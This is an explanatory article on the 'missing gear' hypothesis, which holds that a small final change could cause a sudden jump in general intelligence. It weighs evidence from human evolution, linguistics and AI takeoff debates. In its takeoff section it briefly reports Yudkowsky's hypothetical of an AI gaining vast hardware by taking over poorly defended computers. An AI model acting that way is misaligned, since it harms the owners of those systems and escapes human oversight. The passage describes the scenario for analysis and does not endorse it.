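# Self-modelling, curiosity and other candidate final changes behind a sudden jump in general intelligence

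## What is the missing-gear hypothesis?

The missing-gear hypothesis holds that general intelligence has a threshold. A mind can have nearly everything it needs and still achieve little, until a small final change makes it far more effective. General intelligence here means the ability to learn and solve problems across many unrelated fields, including those that evolution did not prepare a creature for. The hypothesis is one explanation of why humans have far more of this ability than any other animal. Humans farm, prove theorems and have walked on the moon, while chimpanzees do none of these things, though their brains are made of much the same parts. If human evolution crossed such a threshold, the development of artificial intelligence might cross one too, and a system that looked mediocre could become formidable after a modest change.

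Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the idea in his December 2008 essay "Hard Takeoff". The essay was part of a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson expected AI to arrive the way farming and industry did. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his view as many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries, with each invention building on earlier ones. Yudkowsky expected AI to pass through the human range too fast for people to react, which he called a "hard takeoff". Most of his essay gives other reasons to expect a fast transition. He discusses the missing gear for only a few paragraphs, then stops, remarking that the question could fill whole journal issues.

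### The inference from chimpanzees

Yudkowsky argued that human and chimpanzee brains should be similar in design, because the two species share about 95 percent of their DNA and their lines separated only a few million years ago, which is a short time for natural selection to produce complicated new machinery. Yet their abilities differ greatly. He took this mismatch as a sign of a critical threshold somewhere in the abilities that people group under general intelligence.

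The inference works only if performance is not proportional to design. Yudkowsky had made that point some days earlier in *Surprised by Brains*, an imaginary dialogue between a Believer and a Skeptic who have never seen intelligence and are looking at the first humans. The Skeptic reasons that chimpanzees have 95 percent of the human genome and will therefore be 95 percent as good at trading ideas. The Believer offers several possible explanations for a larger gap. Learning might compound during childhood, like interest. Slightly better powers of abstraction might carry a mind much faster through the space of possible solutions. A brain might become strong enough to control itself, setting off a feedback loop. Cognition might have a threshold, with one missing gear making the difference between walking and flying. The human line might have entered a long run of favourable changes that chimpanzees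 never began. All of these effects could also multiply together. The missing gear and self-control thus began as separate guesses. Yudkowsky joined them only in "Hard Takeoff", where he named self-control as something the gear might be.

He was guarded there too, and called the evidence only a light suggestion. A few million years allows for a lot of complex adaptation, so humans could be the sum of many improvements with no decisive last one. As evidence for a decisive change, he cited the gross anatomy of the two brains, which has not diverged much, and an apparently sudden rise in the sophistication of human artefacts some tens of thousands of years ago, which is a contested reading of the archaeological record. He granted that this might have no bearing on AI, since it is built by programmers rather than natural selection. Elsewhere in the same essay he speculated that the change might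 have been more modest. The human brain is about three times as large as a standard primate's at our body size, and the prefrontal cortex six times, but the brain may have little more power than a chimpanzee's, with a few gears that now turn each other with less waste. In that case another sixfold enlargement would not produce a superhuman.

A reader's comment under *Surprised by Brains* gives another reason for caution. Useful genes rarely cross between species, so chimpanzees could not copy an innovation in the proto-human brain. The resulting gap can keep widening whatever the size of the step that opened it. Today's gap includes everything the human line has accumulated since, so it is a poor guide to the size of any one step.

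Yudkowsky still holds the idea but is less specific about the details. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book, he and Nate Soares answer "Probably" to the question *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* They concede that the changes in our ancestors' brains were not sudden, and that nobody knows what carried humans over the threshold. They suggest communication, a grasp of abstract concepts, something nobody has thought of, or a combination of factors that worked only once each was good enough. For AI they add long-term memory and the ability to keep learning. They don't list either of the two candidates from 2008.

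### Why the gear is a metaphor

A clock with one gear missing doesn't run, but it starts again as soon as the gear is put back. One gear makes such a large difference because the clockmaker designed all the other parts around it. Yudkowsky pointed out that evolution cannot produce this kind of discontinuity. Every ancestor of modern humans had to survive and raise young with the brain it had. Natural selection has no foresight, so it cannot assemble parts that will be useful only once a later part appears, and no ape ever had a human brain that was complete except for one piece.

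The last change had to be small enough for mutation and selection to reach from a working ape brain. It also had to improve that brain enormously, although nothing in the brain had evolved to fit it. Most additions to a working machine would not improve it that much, so Yudkowsky thought that anyone who believes in a final leap should explain what the change was.

One possible explanation is that older parts could already do more than they were used for. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, an essay from November 2008, Yudkowsky gives the example of the ribosome, the structure in cells that assembles proteins. When it first evolved, it could already make a far wider range of proteins than cells were making. He thinks some types of neuron probably also contain fairly general learning rules, which evolution reused for many problems beyond the original ones. If an ape brain had many under-used parts,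 a small change that put them to use could improve it a great deal. Yudkowsky does not apply this point to the missing gear, but both of his candidates fit it.

### Two candidates and their predictions

His first candidate was reflection, in which the brain models or controls itself. A creature with this capacity represents its own beliefs, abilities and likely actions, and can use this to check and redirect its thinking. The second was a change in motivation. More curious individuals might have appeared and used their existing brainpower in new ways.

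Yudkowsky predicted that if the human leap came from motivation, the second candidate, no such jump should appear in the development of AI, but AI should be more effective at early stages than human evolutionary history would suggest. He stated no prediction outright for reflection, but the contrast implies that a change in the design of the mind could produce a jump in AI as it did in humans.

He left the reasoning implicit. What follows is a reconstruction, with invented numbers. Suppose that what a mind achieves in science and technology is its raw ability multiplied by the share of that ability which it brings to bear on such problems:

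achievement = ability × share

An ape with an ability of 30 and a share of 1 percent achieves 0.3, while an early human with an ability of 40 and a share of 50 percent achieves 20. The human's ability is only a third greater, but its achievement is nearly 70 times as great, almost entirely because of the larger share.

Now suppose the ape's share was low because apes did not care, and spent their wits on food, rank and mates instead. AI developers decide what a system works on, so they can set the share at 90 percent from the first prototype. As ability climbs through 10, 20, 30 and 40, achievement climbs through 9, 18, 27 and 36, without a jump. But at an ability of 30, the AI achieves 27, where the ape managed 0.3. Yudkowsky predicted both the steady climb and the AI's large lead over an ape of equal ability.

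Suppose instead that the share was low because the ape brain could not supervise itself. It lost lines of thought, missed its own errors and could not stick to a plan. Choosing better problems for an AI would not fix this. Until developers build the missing capacity, their system stays at 1 percent, as the ape did, and its achievement rises only from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.3 as its ability grows from 10 to 30. If the capacity then raises the share to 50 percent, achievement jumps from 0.3 to 15 in one step, with ability still at 30.

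On this reconstruction, whether developers can set the share at will from the start matters more than whether the change is one of design or motive. Self-monitoring might be easy to add early, in which case AI would show no jump even if reflection was what caused the jump in humans. Curiosity might be hard to specify, so a change of motive could arrive late and all at once. Developers may also believe they have aimed a system well while it still has latent capability, which is ability it does not use because nothing directs it to. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later made a similar but broader argument that humans look like a jump because evolution was not selecting for technology or culture until late.

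### Other ways to get a jump

Writers on AI often confuse the missing gear with several other mechanisms that could also bring rapid gains. The most similar is a single great insight, which some call the "secret sauce". The research group AI Impacts discusses it as "one algorithm" in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence). The argument is that if intelligence is conceptually simple, researchers might discover it in very few steps, perhaps one, each bringing enormous progress. AI Impacts finds this argument weak because people have invented many simple things before and large discontinuities have still been rare. A missing gear, by contrast, may be just a tweak, and its effect depends on everything already in place, so the same tweak would do next to nothing for a cruder mind.

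In a cascade, many modest improvements follow one another because each brings the next within reach. Yudkowsky describes a cascade in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* when he gives his own guess about human origins, which he called unoriginal. Apes already had to model one another, and in the human line that task led to better self-modelling. Self-modelling supported recursion, the nesting of one structure inside another of the same type, and recursion enabled language. Language gave rise to politics, which increased the pressure to outwit rivals, and that led to sexual selection for wit. He added "or something" because the order of events is hard to tell from fossils. Natural selection worked at a constant rate throughout, but in his phrase "we fell up the stairs", while the chimpanzee line never began the sequence. He thinks farming started a similar cascade, in which settled farming led to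 regular trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing.

Self-modelling appears in both of Yudkowsky's accounts. As a missing gear, it comes last and causes the whole leap by itself. In the cascade, it comes second, brings a modest gain, and makes possible further changes that take selection a long time to produce. Evidence that self-modelling mattered in human evolution would not show which account is right unless we also knew how much else changed afterwards.

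Yudkowsky's main argument in "Hard Takeoff" was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the abilities it uses to improve AI. He compared it to reinvesting the returns on a bond. If a fixed source of effort improves something at a steady rate *m*, the total after time *t* is *y = mt*, a straight line. If the thing being improved also does the improving, the rate depends on the level already reached, so *dy/dt = my*, and the solution is the exponential curve *y = e^(mt)*. He expected a real process of this kind either to peter out or to explode, much as a nuclear reactor is either below or above the point of a self-sustaining reaction. The equation does not establish that, because the curve rises as slowly as one likes if *m* is small enough. No human ancestor redesigned its own brain, and Yudkowsky counted the arrival of human intelligence as a discontinuity that occurred without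 recursion, so the missing gear is a separate argument. The two could combine if the gear were the ability to do AI research. He also expected a further jump when an AI understands the theory of AI well enough to rewrite the standard textbook.

A sudden gain in computing power is the easiest of these to distinguish from a missing gear. Yudkowsky imagined an AI whose planned improvements to itself would take fifty years. It then acquires vastly more hardware by taking over poorly defended computers or renting them. Elsewhere in the essay he guessed that 10,000 times the computing power might make an AI only ten times faster, which would shorten the fifty years to five. The added hardware leaves the AI's design unchanged, whereas a missing gear is a slight change in design on the same hardware.

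### Sudden and merely fast

We can define a "jump" more precisely using AI Impacts' concept of a discontinuity, an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above its past trend. The group's *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* calculates the size of a discontinuity by taking the number of years the gain would have required at the old rate and subtracting the years it actually took. In the group's example, a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts classes discontinuities of 10 to 100 years as moderate and anything above that as large.

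This method detects a break from the trend, and a process can be extremely fast without one. For example, two AI projects might score their systems every year, both starting at 1 and reaching 1,024 after ten years.

| Year | Project that doubles its score every year | Project that gains 1 a year, then jumps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 64 | 7 |
| 9 | 512 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

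The first project is fast but continuous. It gains 512 points in its last year, but anyone who had noticed the doubling could have predicted this, so the discontinuity is zero. The second project gains 1,014 points in its last year. At its earlier rate of 1 point a year, that gain would have taken 1,014 years, so subtracting the year that passed leaves a discontinuity of 1,013 years. An observer in year 9 would have good warning of only the first outcome, because nothing in the second project's progress up to then points to the jump.

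Recursive self-improvement belongs in the first column unless something abrupt sets it off. AI Impacts makes this point about the intelligence explosion, which, strictly speaking, is not a discontinuity because each step is only a little faster than the last. A missing gear belongs in the second column. A cascade can look like either, depending on whether one examines it generation by generation or over several million years.

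AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, begun in 2015 and last substantially updated in 2020, looked for real technologies that behaved like the second column. It examined 38 historical trends, most of them chosen because they looked likely to contain breaks, and found ten events that produced a large discontinuity clearly outside the earlier trend. The results could depend heavily on the measure used. Nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive, but the investigation found no clear sign of progress in their cost-effectiveness.

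The same difficulty is worse for human evolution. AI Impacts states the argument from hominids as evidence of discontinuous progress in the returns to intelligence, if not in intelligence itself. The missing-gear hypothesis is a claim of this kind, that a slight change in the brain abruptly changed what the brain could achieve. Nobody has measurements of hominid achievement over time from which to calculate a trend. It is also unclear whose achievement to measure, since humans may owe their success less to cleverer individuals than to groups that share innovations through language.

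## Did human evolution contain a jump that needs explaining?

Today's gap between humans and chimpanzees is a poor guide to the size of any one step. All the species in between are extinct, so the evidence has to come from skulls, tools and genes. Skulls show the size of a brain but little about how it worked, tools survive only in some places, and nobody knows the effects of most of the mutations that separate us from our extinct relatives.

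### How the brain grew

Researchers estimate the brain size of an extinct species from the space inside its skull. The palaeoanthropologist Ian Tattersall gives the averages below in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023). Several are based on a few skulls. The average for living chimpanzees is 405 millilitres.

| Species or group | Approximate date | Mean volume (ml) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
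| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million years ago | 360–370 | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million | 446 | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.0–1.5 million | 609 | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* (Kenya) | 1.6 million | 825 | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3 million–110,000 | 959 | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000–200,000 | 1,227 | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 175,000–40,000 | 1,415 | 25 |
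| *Homo sapiens*, late Ice Age | 50,000–12,000 | 1,499 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, living | today | 1,330 | over 500 |

Brains therefore grew about fourfold in seven million years, with most of the growth in the last two million, and then shrank by roughly 11 percent. Yudkowsky's remark that human and chimpanzee brains have not diverged much in gross anatomy is fair as to layout, but the brains differ greatly in size and growth. The review *Evolution, development, and plasticity of the human brain* (2013) puts a newborn human's brain at 400 cubic centimetres and a newborn chimpanzee's at 145. The human brain then has a growth spurt in its first two years that the chimpanzee's lacks. Any small final change would have been in addition to these differences in size and growth.

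The growth in brain size looks less gradual on closer inspection. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combined fourteen earlier studies into one series of 233 fossils and found four phases. Brain size barely changed from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, levelled off until about 700,000 years ago, and then grew again almost to the present. Some of the boundaries between phases are imprecise by several hundred thousand years.

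Gingerich also estimated that average brain size typically moved up or down by 0.15 standard deviations in a single generation (a standard deviation measures how much individuals in one population differ from each other). That is almost exactly the median of 814 rates that biologists have measured in living populations. The whole increase came to about 13 standard deviations over some 127,600 generations, but it would have taken fewer than 90 if every step had gone in the same direction. Even the phases of growth were slow compared with what ordinary selection can do, so brain size gives no reason to invoke an extraordinary mutation.

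Specialists still disagree about whether brains grew mainly within species or when new species appeared. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed 285 skulls, accounting for body size and for uncertainty about dates and ancestry. They found that relative brain size rose within each species, and faster in the later ones. The appearance of a new species did not predict an extra gain. Tattersall instead thinks the fossils show that brain size stayed much the same for long periods and that most increases came with new species.

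Part of this dispute is about how to classify the fossils. A researcher who sorts them into few species will find more of the growth within species, and Tattersall thinks his colleagues recognise far too few. But this cannot be the whole explanation. *Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben-Dor and Barkai, 2026) reports an analysis by Du and colleagues in which between 64 and 88 percent of the growth occurred within lineages, depending on how broadly the fossils were classified.

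In the newest work, *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, Hubbe and Harvati (2026) doubt that selection steadily favoured bigger brains. They compared six models of change on 63 fossil and 24 recent skulls. For the main change in braincase shape in our own line, a random walk, in which each step is as likely to go one way as the other, had 96 percent of the statistical support, and steady selection had under 4 percent. For overall braincase size, a model of no lasting change had the most support. Since the braincase plainly grew, this result suggests the data cannot separate the models well. The steady-selection model also fitted the main shape changes better before the method penalised it for being more complex. Hubbe and Harvati concede that their eight groups of skulls may be too few to detect short bursts.

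A few studies find a sharper change. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026) describes a steep upturn in relative brain size when our genus, *Homo*, appeared about 2.5 million years ago. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (2019) found that models with accelerating growth fitted better than models without it. An upturn that continues for two million years looks much more like a cascade of changes than a single final one. Püschel and colleagues likewise think the acceleration fits a feedback between brain size and social life, culture, technology or language.

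Yudkowsky himself later used the steadiness of the record to argue for fast AI progress. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he observed that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He inferred that evolution did not need exponentially more effort for each further gain in intelligence, though he called the comparison "incredibly oversimplified". His argument requires returns on effort to hold up throughout, but it does not require a threshold.

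### More neurons of the same kind

Brain growth alone may explain human intelligence. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimates neuron numbers by dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei in samples of it. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), she put the human total at about 86 billion, roughly what one would expect of any primate with a brain our size. She therefore sees ours as an ordinary but very large primate brain. Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi make a similar argument about thought in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024). They argue that humans can take in, retain and process more information than other animals, and that this general increase accounts for abilities that other researchers have credited to special mental mechanisms.

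This explanation doesn't require a missing component, but it does allow for sudden effects. A creature that can hold four things in mind at once can't solve a problem that requires holding five, so steady growth in capacity could make a particular skill possible quite suddenly. But skills with different requirements would appear at different times, so we would expect a long series of small advances rather than a single leap.

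Brain size alone does not easily explain the last part of human evolution. Neanderthals had brains about as large as those of the *Homo sapiens* who replaced them, and living people have smaller brains than their Ice Age ancestors but have achieved far more. Tattersall points out that much earlier, before about 2.8 million years ago, some australopith, a small-brained early relative, was already making stone tools, and that australopith brains did not grow afterwards. Something besides brain volume must have mattered, but this does not refute the neuron account, because skull volume is only a rough guide to the number of neurons and their connections.

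### The revolution that may not have happened

The other evidence for the 2008 argument was a sudden improvement in artefacts when the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, arrived. Europe did see such a change. Neanderthals had left mainly stone tools there for a very long time, and then ivory figurines, bone flutes and cave paintings began to appear a little over 40,000 years ago.

Richard Klein, an archaeologist at Stanford University, attributed this change to a biological cause. People with nearly modern skeletons had lived in Africa for more than 100,000 years, but he judged that until about 50,000 years ago they behaved much like Neanderthals. He proposed that a mutation around that time rewired the brain, perhaps making fully modern language possible. Such rewiring need not alter the skull, so fossils cannot confirm or rule out the idea, and the evidence for it has to come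 from archaeology.

In *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2000), Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks challenged the archaeological case for a jump. They reviewed the African evidence for behaviours that supposedly appeared together 50,000 years ago, including making blades and bone tools, fishing, using pigments and exchanging goods over long distances. These behaviours appeared in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier than that, and at different times in different places. McBrearty and Brooks concluded that the European record looks like a revolution because modern humans arrived there with habits developed elsewhere, and because archaeologists had dug far more in Europe than in Africa.

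Later finds have mostly supported their view. Excavators at Blombos Cave in South Africa have recovered engraved ochre and shell beads more than 70,000 years old, and beads from Bizmoune Cave in Morocco are about twice that age. About 300,000 years ago, people at Olorgesailie in Kenya were using pigments and fetching obsidian from tens of kilometres away. Klein has replied that the early examples are scattered, that some of their dates are doubtful, and that such behaviour became routine only after 50,000 years ago. He has a point about the scatter. But if people in one region made beads and then stopped for millennia, they were evidently able to make them, and what needs explaining is why the habit did not last. A mutation does not explain that, but small or shifting populations might.

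The late date also creates a genetic difficulty. Most estimates put the earliest separations among living human populations well before 100,000 years ago. To become universal, a mutation that arose 50,000 years ago would have had to spread to all the populations that had already separated.

Measurements of stone tools may track achievement better than a list of striking objects does, and Ben-Dor and Barkai gather several. The number of separate steps needed to make a tool barely changed until about 600,000 years ago and has risen since. The length of cutting edge that toolmakers got from a given weight of stone rose sharply up to the Middle Palaeolithic, the age of the Neanderthals, and then improved little. Stone pieces shrank fastest after that, as people began setting small blades into composite weapons. Ben-Dor and Barkai advocate their own theory, that human evolution followed from a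 decline in the size of prey, but most of these measurements come from other researchers.

No single date stands out across all the measures. Based on the count of manufacturing steps, the best candidate for a turning point is 600,000 years ago. That is close to when Gingerich's second phase of brain growth begins and when, according to Tattersall, *Homo heidelbergensis* was making the first known throwing spears and tools with handles and building the first known shelters. This date is more than half a million years earlier than the revolution in the 2008 essay.

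Tattersall nevertheless believes in a late leap, but one that required no late mutation. He thinks the reorganisation that produced the *Homo sapiens* skeleton, by about 230,000 years ago, also produced a brain capable of symbolic thought, but that this capacity went unused at first. In his account, somebody invented language around 100,000 years ago, and it spread quickly among people who already had the brains for it. He compares this to birds, whose ancestors had feathers long before they flew. If he is right, the final change behind the leap was the invention of language.

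He also cites the recent shrinking of the brain, which he attributes to symbolic thought needing less brain tissue than the older, intuitive kind. The timing fits this explanation poorly, because his own figures show that brains were still large in the late Ice Age, averaging 1,499 millilitres, tens of thousands of years after he says symbolic thought began.

### Testing a single mutation

In *Why Only Us* (2016), the linguist Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick trace human language to one operation, which they call Merge. Theirs is the closest proposal in the scientific literature to the idea that humans gained one missing mechanism. Merge takes two items and makes a set of them, and the set can then serve as an item itself. It turns *the* and *book* into {*the*, *book*}, then adds *bought* to make {*bought*, {*the*, *book*}}, and so on without limit. Chomsky and Berwick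 think that only humans have Merge and that it came from a single mutation that slightly rewired one person's brain. They argue that there was too little time for several mutations to arise and spread.

Population genetics can test that last claim. De Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, granted the rest of Berwick and Chomsky's argument and asked whether one large mutation is a more likely route than several smaller ones. They split the problem into two steps: a mutation must first occur, and then it must spread until everyone has it, which geneticists call fixation.

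They took the conditions largely from the hypothesis. The window was about 100,000 years. The breeding population was at most 10,000 to 15,000 people, and probably closer to 1,500, the approximate size of a language group among modern hunter-gatherers. The mutation had to work in a single copy, since on this theory a person either has Merge or does not. Its benefit could not depend on how many others had it, because Berwick and Chomsky hold that language first helped people to think, not to talk. This assumption helps their case, because if the benefit had come from conversation, the first carrier would have had nobody to talk to and the mutation would have been far less likely to spread.

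Geneticists express the benefit as a selection coefficient, *s*. A person with the mutation leaves on average 1 + *s* children for each child of a person without it, so *s* = 0.1 means 10 percent more and *s* = 1 means twice as many. De Boer and colleagues treated doubling as the largest plausible effect of one mutation, because many other things limited family size in prehistory.

Most new mutations vanish by chance even when they are useful, because their first few carriers may happen to leave no children. For a single carrier in a population of this size, the formula for the probability of fixation reduces almost exactly to

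1 − *e*^(−2*s*/(2 + *s*))

This favours mutations with large benefits. One that doubles the number of children has about an even chance of spreading to everybody, and if it spreads, it does so quickly. A mutation with a small benefit usually disappears, and takes much longer to spread if it survives. Neither the odds of spreading nor the time required counts against the single-mutation theory.

The difficulty is getting the mutation in the first place. De Boer and colleagues used a result by the biologist H. Allen Orr, which applies to a creature that selection has already shaped well. Only a few possible mutations would improve such a creature, and their advantages should follow an exponential distribution, in which each equal increase in advantage makes a mutation rarer by the same factor. The chance that a beneficial mutation has an advantage of at least *s* is then *e*^(−α*s*), where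 1/α is the average advantage. Nobody has the figures for humans, so they estimated α from a small set of experiments on viruses, which gave values between 37 and 53. They used 30 to avoid any bias against large mutations. The two formulas then give the following results.

| Advantage *s* | Chance that a beneficial mutation is at least this large | Chance that a mutation of this size spreads to everyone |
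|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 41 percent | 3 percent |
| 0.1 | 5 percent | 9 percent |
| 0.3 | 1 in 8,100 | 23 percent |
| 1 | 1 in 11 trillion | 49 percent |

A mutation with an advantage of 1 is about five times as likely to spread as one with an advantage of 0.1, but it is some 500 billion times as rare, so it is far less likely to both arise and spread.

Finally, de Boer and colleagues simulated the alternative by drawing successful mutations at random and adding up their advantages until the total reached 1. A single mutation almost never reached that total. Under these formulas, the average successful mutation has an advantage of 0.06 or 0.07, which implies about fifteen of them. Their sizes varied widely, however, and nearly every run included at least one with an advantage between 0.1 and 0.4. De Boer and colleagues concluded that the most likely history is a moderate number of moderately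 large mutations.

The virus data are weak evidence for the assumed average benefit, but the conclusion does not depend on its exact value. For even 1 percent of beneficial mutations to double a person's number of children, the average one would have to raise that number by more than 20 percent, around seven times the assumed figure. The assumption that the distribution is exponential matters more, since a fatter tail would make large jumps more common. The gradual alternative also assumes that small improvements help independently and add up. Anyone who thinks half of Merge is useless will reject that assumption.

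Another limitation matters most for the missing-gear hypothesis, which is about what a mind can achieve. De Boer and colleagues measured the size of a mutation by how many more children its carriers have, because Berwick and Chomsky had claimed an enormous advantage of that kind. A mutation that gave its carriers 5 percent more children would be quite ordinary in this model, yet it might eventually make farming and mathematics possible. The result is therefore strong evidence against a final change that transformed its first carrier's life, but much weaker evidence against a modest change whose larger consequences took a thousand generations to appear.

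Berwick and Chomsky also argue, independently of timing, that Merge must have arrived all at once because it cannot be divided into parts. Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, answer that this confuses what the brain does with how it does it. An operation can be indivisible in theory while the tissue that performs it depends on many genes that changed at different times. They say the same reasoning could be used to claim a single mutation for counting or walking upright, since half-counting is just as hard to imagine. They know of no case in which one mutation produced a new behaviour.

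They also suggest that Merge might be divisible after all. Some sentences nest one relation inside another, as in "the cat the dog chased escaped". In Swiss German, some relations cross instead, and keeping track of these takes more memory. The abilities to handle nesting and crossing could have evolved separately. *Minimalism in the Light of Biology* (2019) similarly objects that Merge is only a word for "combine" and that linguists use it to cover several separable properties.

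Berwick and Chomsky (2019), in *All or nothing*, reject the two-step proposal as a misunderstanding of both set formation and formal language theory, but agree that language as a whole must have evolved in many steps. That agreement matters more here than the dispute over crossed sentences, because if many changes came before Merge, and perhaps others after it, then Merge was at most one important part among several. The point about levels of description also holds even if Merge is indivisible. Boeckx is an author of both critiques, so they are not independent.

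Geneticists have not found a candidate genetic change for such a jump, though they can now list the changes that nearly all living people share and that Neanderthals and other archaic humans lacked. De Boer and colleagues describe these changes as rare and note that none is specifically tied to language. Martins and Boeckx think it unlikely that any of them directly produced a mental operation.

### Individuals or groups

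In all of these explanations, the difference lies within the individual mind. Esther Herrmann, Josep Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested how large that difference is before schooling can widen it. They gave the same tasks to 105 German children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as it moved, judging which of two amounts was larger, or choosing a suitable tool. Others were social, such as copying a demonstrated solution, following someone's gaze or understanding a pointing finger.

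On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both averaged about 68 percent correct, and the orangutans 59 percent. On the social tasks, the children averaged about 74 percent, the chimpanzees 36 percent and the orangutans 33 percent. Greater general intelligence should have raised the children's scores on both sets of tasks. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have an early, specialised ability to learn from other people, and that much of the rest of human intelligence develops through using it.

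Critics objected that the comparison was unfair because the experimenters were human, so only the children were dealing with their own species. This would matter most on the tasks where the apes did badly. The children's age also limits the finding. Equal scores at two and a half show that the human advantage in physical reasoning develops late, but they don't show why. The children's brains were still growing, so a difference in reasoning could emerge later without any help from culture.

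Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, attributes human success almost entirely to accumulated culture. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that humans are not especially good at solving problems alone. They rely on tools, recipes and routines built up over generations, many of which no user could have invented or can fully explain. Some of his evidence comes from stranded explorers. When Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies in the Australian interior in 1861, they ate nardoo, a fern that local people made safe through careful preparation. The explorers had the same brains as the locals but lacked their accumulated knowledge. They skipped essential steps, and both died in country where others lived well.

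Henrich also points to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia about 10,000 years ago or earlier. Its few thousand people seem to have given up bone tools and fishing. He takes this as a sign that a small, isolated group loses skills faster than it replaces them, though other researchers dispute both the facts and the cause. Knowledge builds up only if people copy it faithfully enough, and how faithfully can be calculated. A small improvement in copying could therefore have large effects if it took a group past that threshold.

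Culture explains the most recent and most spectacular part of the gap better than any rival explanation. Farming, writing and spaceflight all belong to roughly the last 12,000 years, during which brains did not grow. Culture is weaker at explaining how the gap began. Chimpanzees also learn from each other, and their groups differ in local habits, but those habits do not build up into anything like a kayak or a calendar. To explain why our ancestors' habits did accumulate, Henrich proposes that genes and culture drove each other, with better learners benefiting from richer traditions. De Boer and colleagues favour the same kind of account for language.

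### What a final change would have to explain

The large discontinuity described in the 2008 essay is hard to find in this evidence. Brains grew over two million years, tools improved at different times depending on the measure, and the burst of art in Europe had forerunners in Africa. There is still a very wide gap in achievement, but most of it opened long after our species had its present brain. A final change could still explain the gap, but only if its main effects came late.

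Anyone proposing such a change first has to say when it happened, and each likely date raises a problem. If it happened 600,000 years ago, Neanderthals probably inherited it too, in which case it cannot be what set us apart from them. If it arose with our own species, they must explain why symbolic objects took another 100,000 years or more to become common. If it happened 50,000 years ago, it does not explain the earlier African beads, and it would have had to reach populations that had already separated. An invention such as language could have spread between groups faster than a gene, but the brain must already have been capable of it, and that capability would also need explaining.

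The change must also have given a modest advantage from the start. If it was better self-control or greater curiosity, the first individuals with it must have had a few more surviving children, for example because they foraged better or made fewer fatal mistakes. The trait would also have to be missing or much weaker in chimpanzees.

The test battery narrows the candidates further, because the new trait should leave a two-year-old no better than a chimpanzee at tracking hidden food but much better at learning from an adult. Reflection does not obviously predict that pattern, unless modelling one's own mind and modelling other people's draw on the same ability. A change of motive predicts it more naturally if the new interest was in other people. Curiosity about the physical world fits less well, because it ought to have given the children a lead in the tasks where they had none.

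## How could a small final change produce a large jump?

A change that left its first carriers only slightly better off could still have led to farming and spaceflight if something multiplied its effect. It might have repaired the one weak part in a system whose parts all depend on each other, or pushed a self-reinforcing process past the point where it sustains itself. It might have raised a steadily improving ability past a level at which it suddenly became useful. Or it might have put an existing ability to a new use without adding a new one.

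### Parts that multiply

Complements are parts that each raise the value of the others, and the simplest formula for them is a product. Suppose a task has ten parts, a mind gets part *i* right with probability *q_i*, and mistakes in different parts are independent. Then

success = *q_1* × *q_2* × … × *q_10*

With nine parts at 0.9 and one at 0.1, the chance of success is 0.9^9 × 0.1, or about 0.039 (one attempt in 26). Raising the weak part to 0.9 increases the chance to 0.9^10, or about 0.35 (better than one in three). Changing one part of the ten therefore makes success nine times as likely. If performance were the average of the parts instead of their product, the same change would raise it only from 0.82 to 0.90.

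*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) uses this kind of formula to explain why output differs so much between rich and poor countries. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of parts and was destroyed by the failure of one, an O-ring. In Kremer's model, a worker's skill *q* is the expected share of a product's full value that survives the worker's task. A *q* of 0.95 may mean a 5 percent chance of ruining the product, or a certain loss of 5 percent of its value. A firm cannot make up for low skill by hiring more workers, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one. Improving one worker's skill adds more value when the other workers are more skilled.

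Kremer's formula can also produce steep gains when no part is especially weak. If all ten parts improve together from 0.8 to 0.9, success more than triples, from 0.107 to 0.349. A large difference in achievement between two species could therefore come from many slight improvements, without a decisive final one.

Kremer had factories and restaurants in mind, and we are assuming that mental abilities combine in the same way. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* presents another economic model, in which a problem at any point in the chain can greatly reduce output if inputs are complements, but the best performers matter most if inputs can easily replace one another. A mind that can solve a problem by several methods is closer to the second case, so it would gain little from repairing any one of them.

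### Feedback near a threshold

Suppose one event triggers *k* further events on average, and each of those triggers *k* more. The total is 1 + *k* + *k*^2 + *k*^3 and so on. If *k* is below 1, this adds up to

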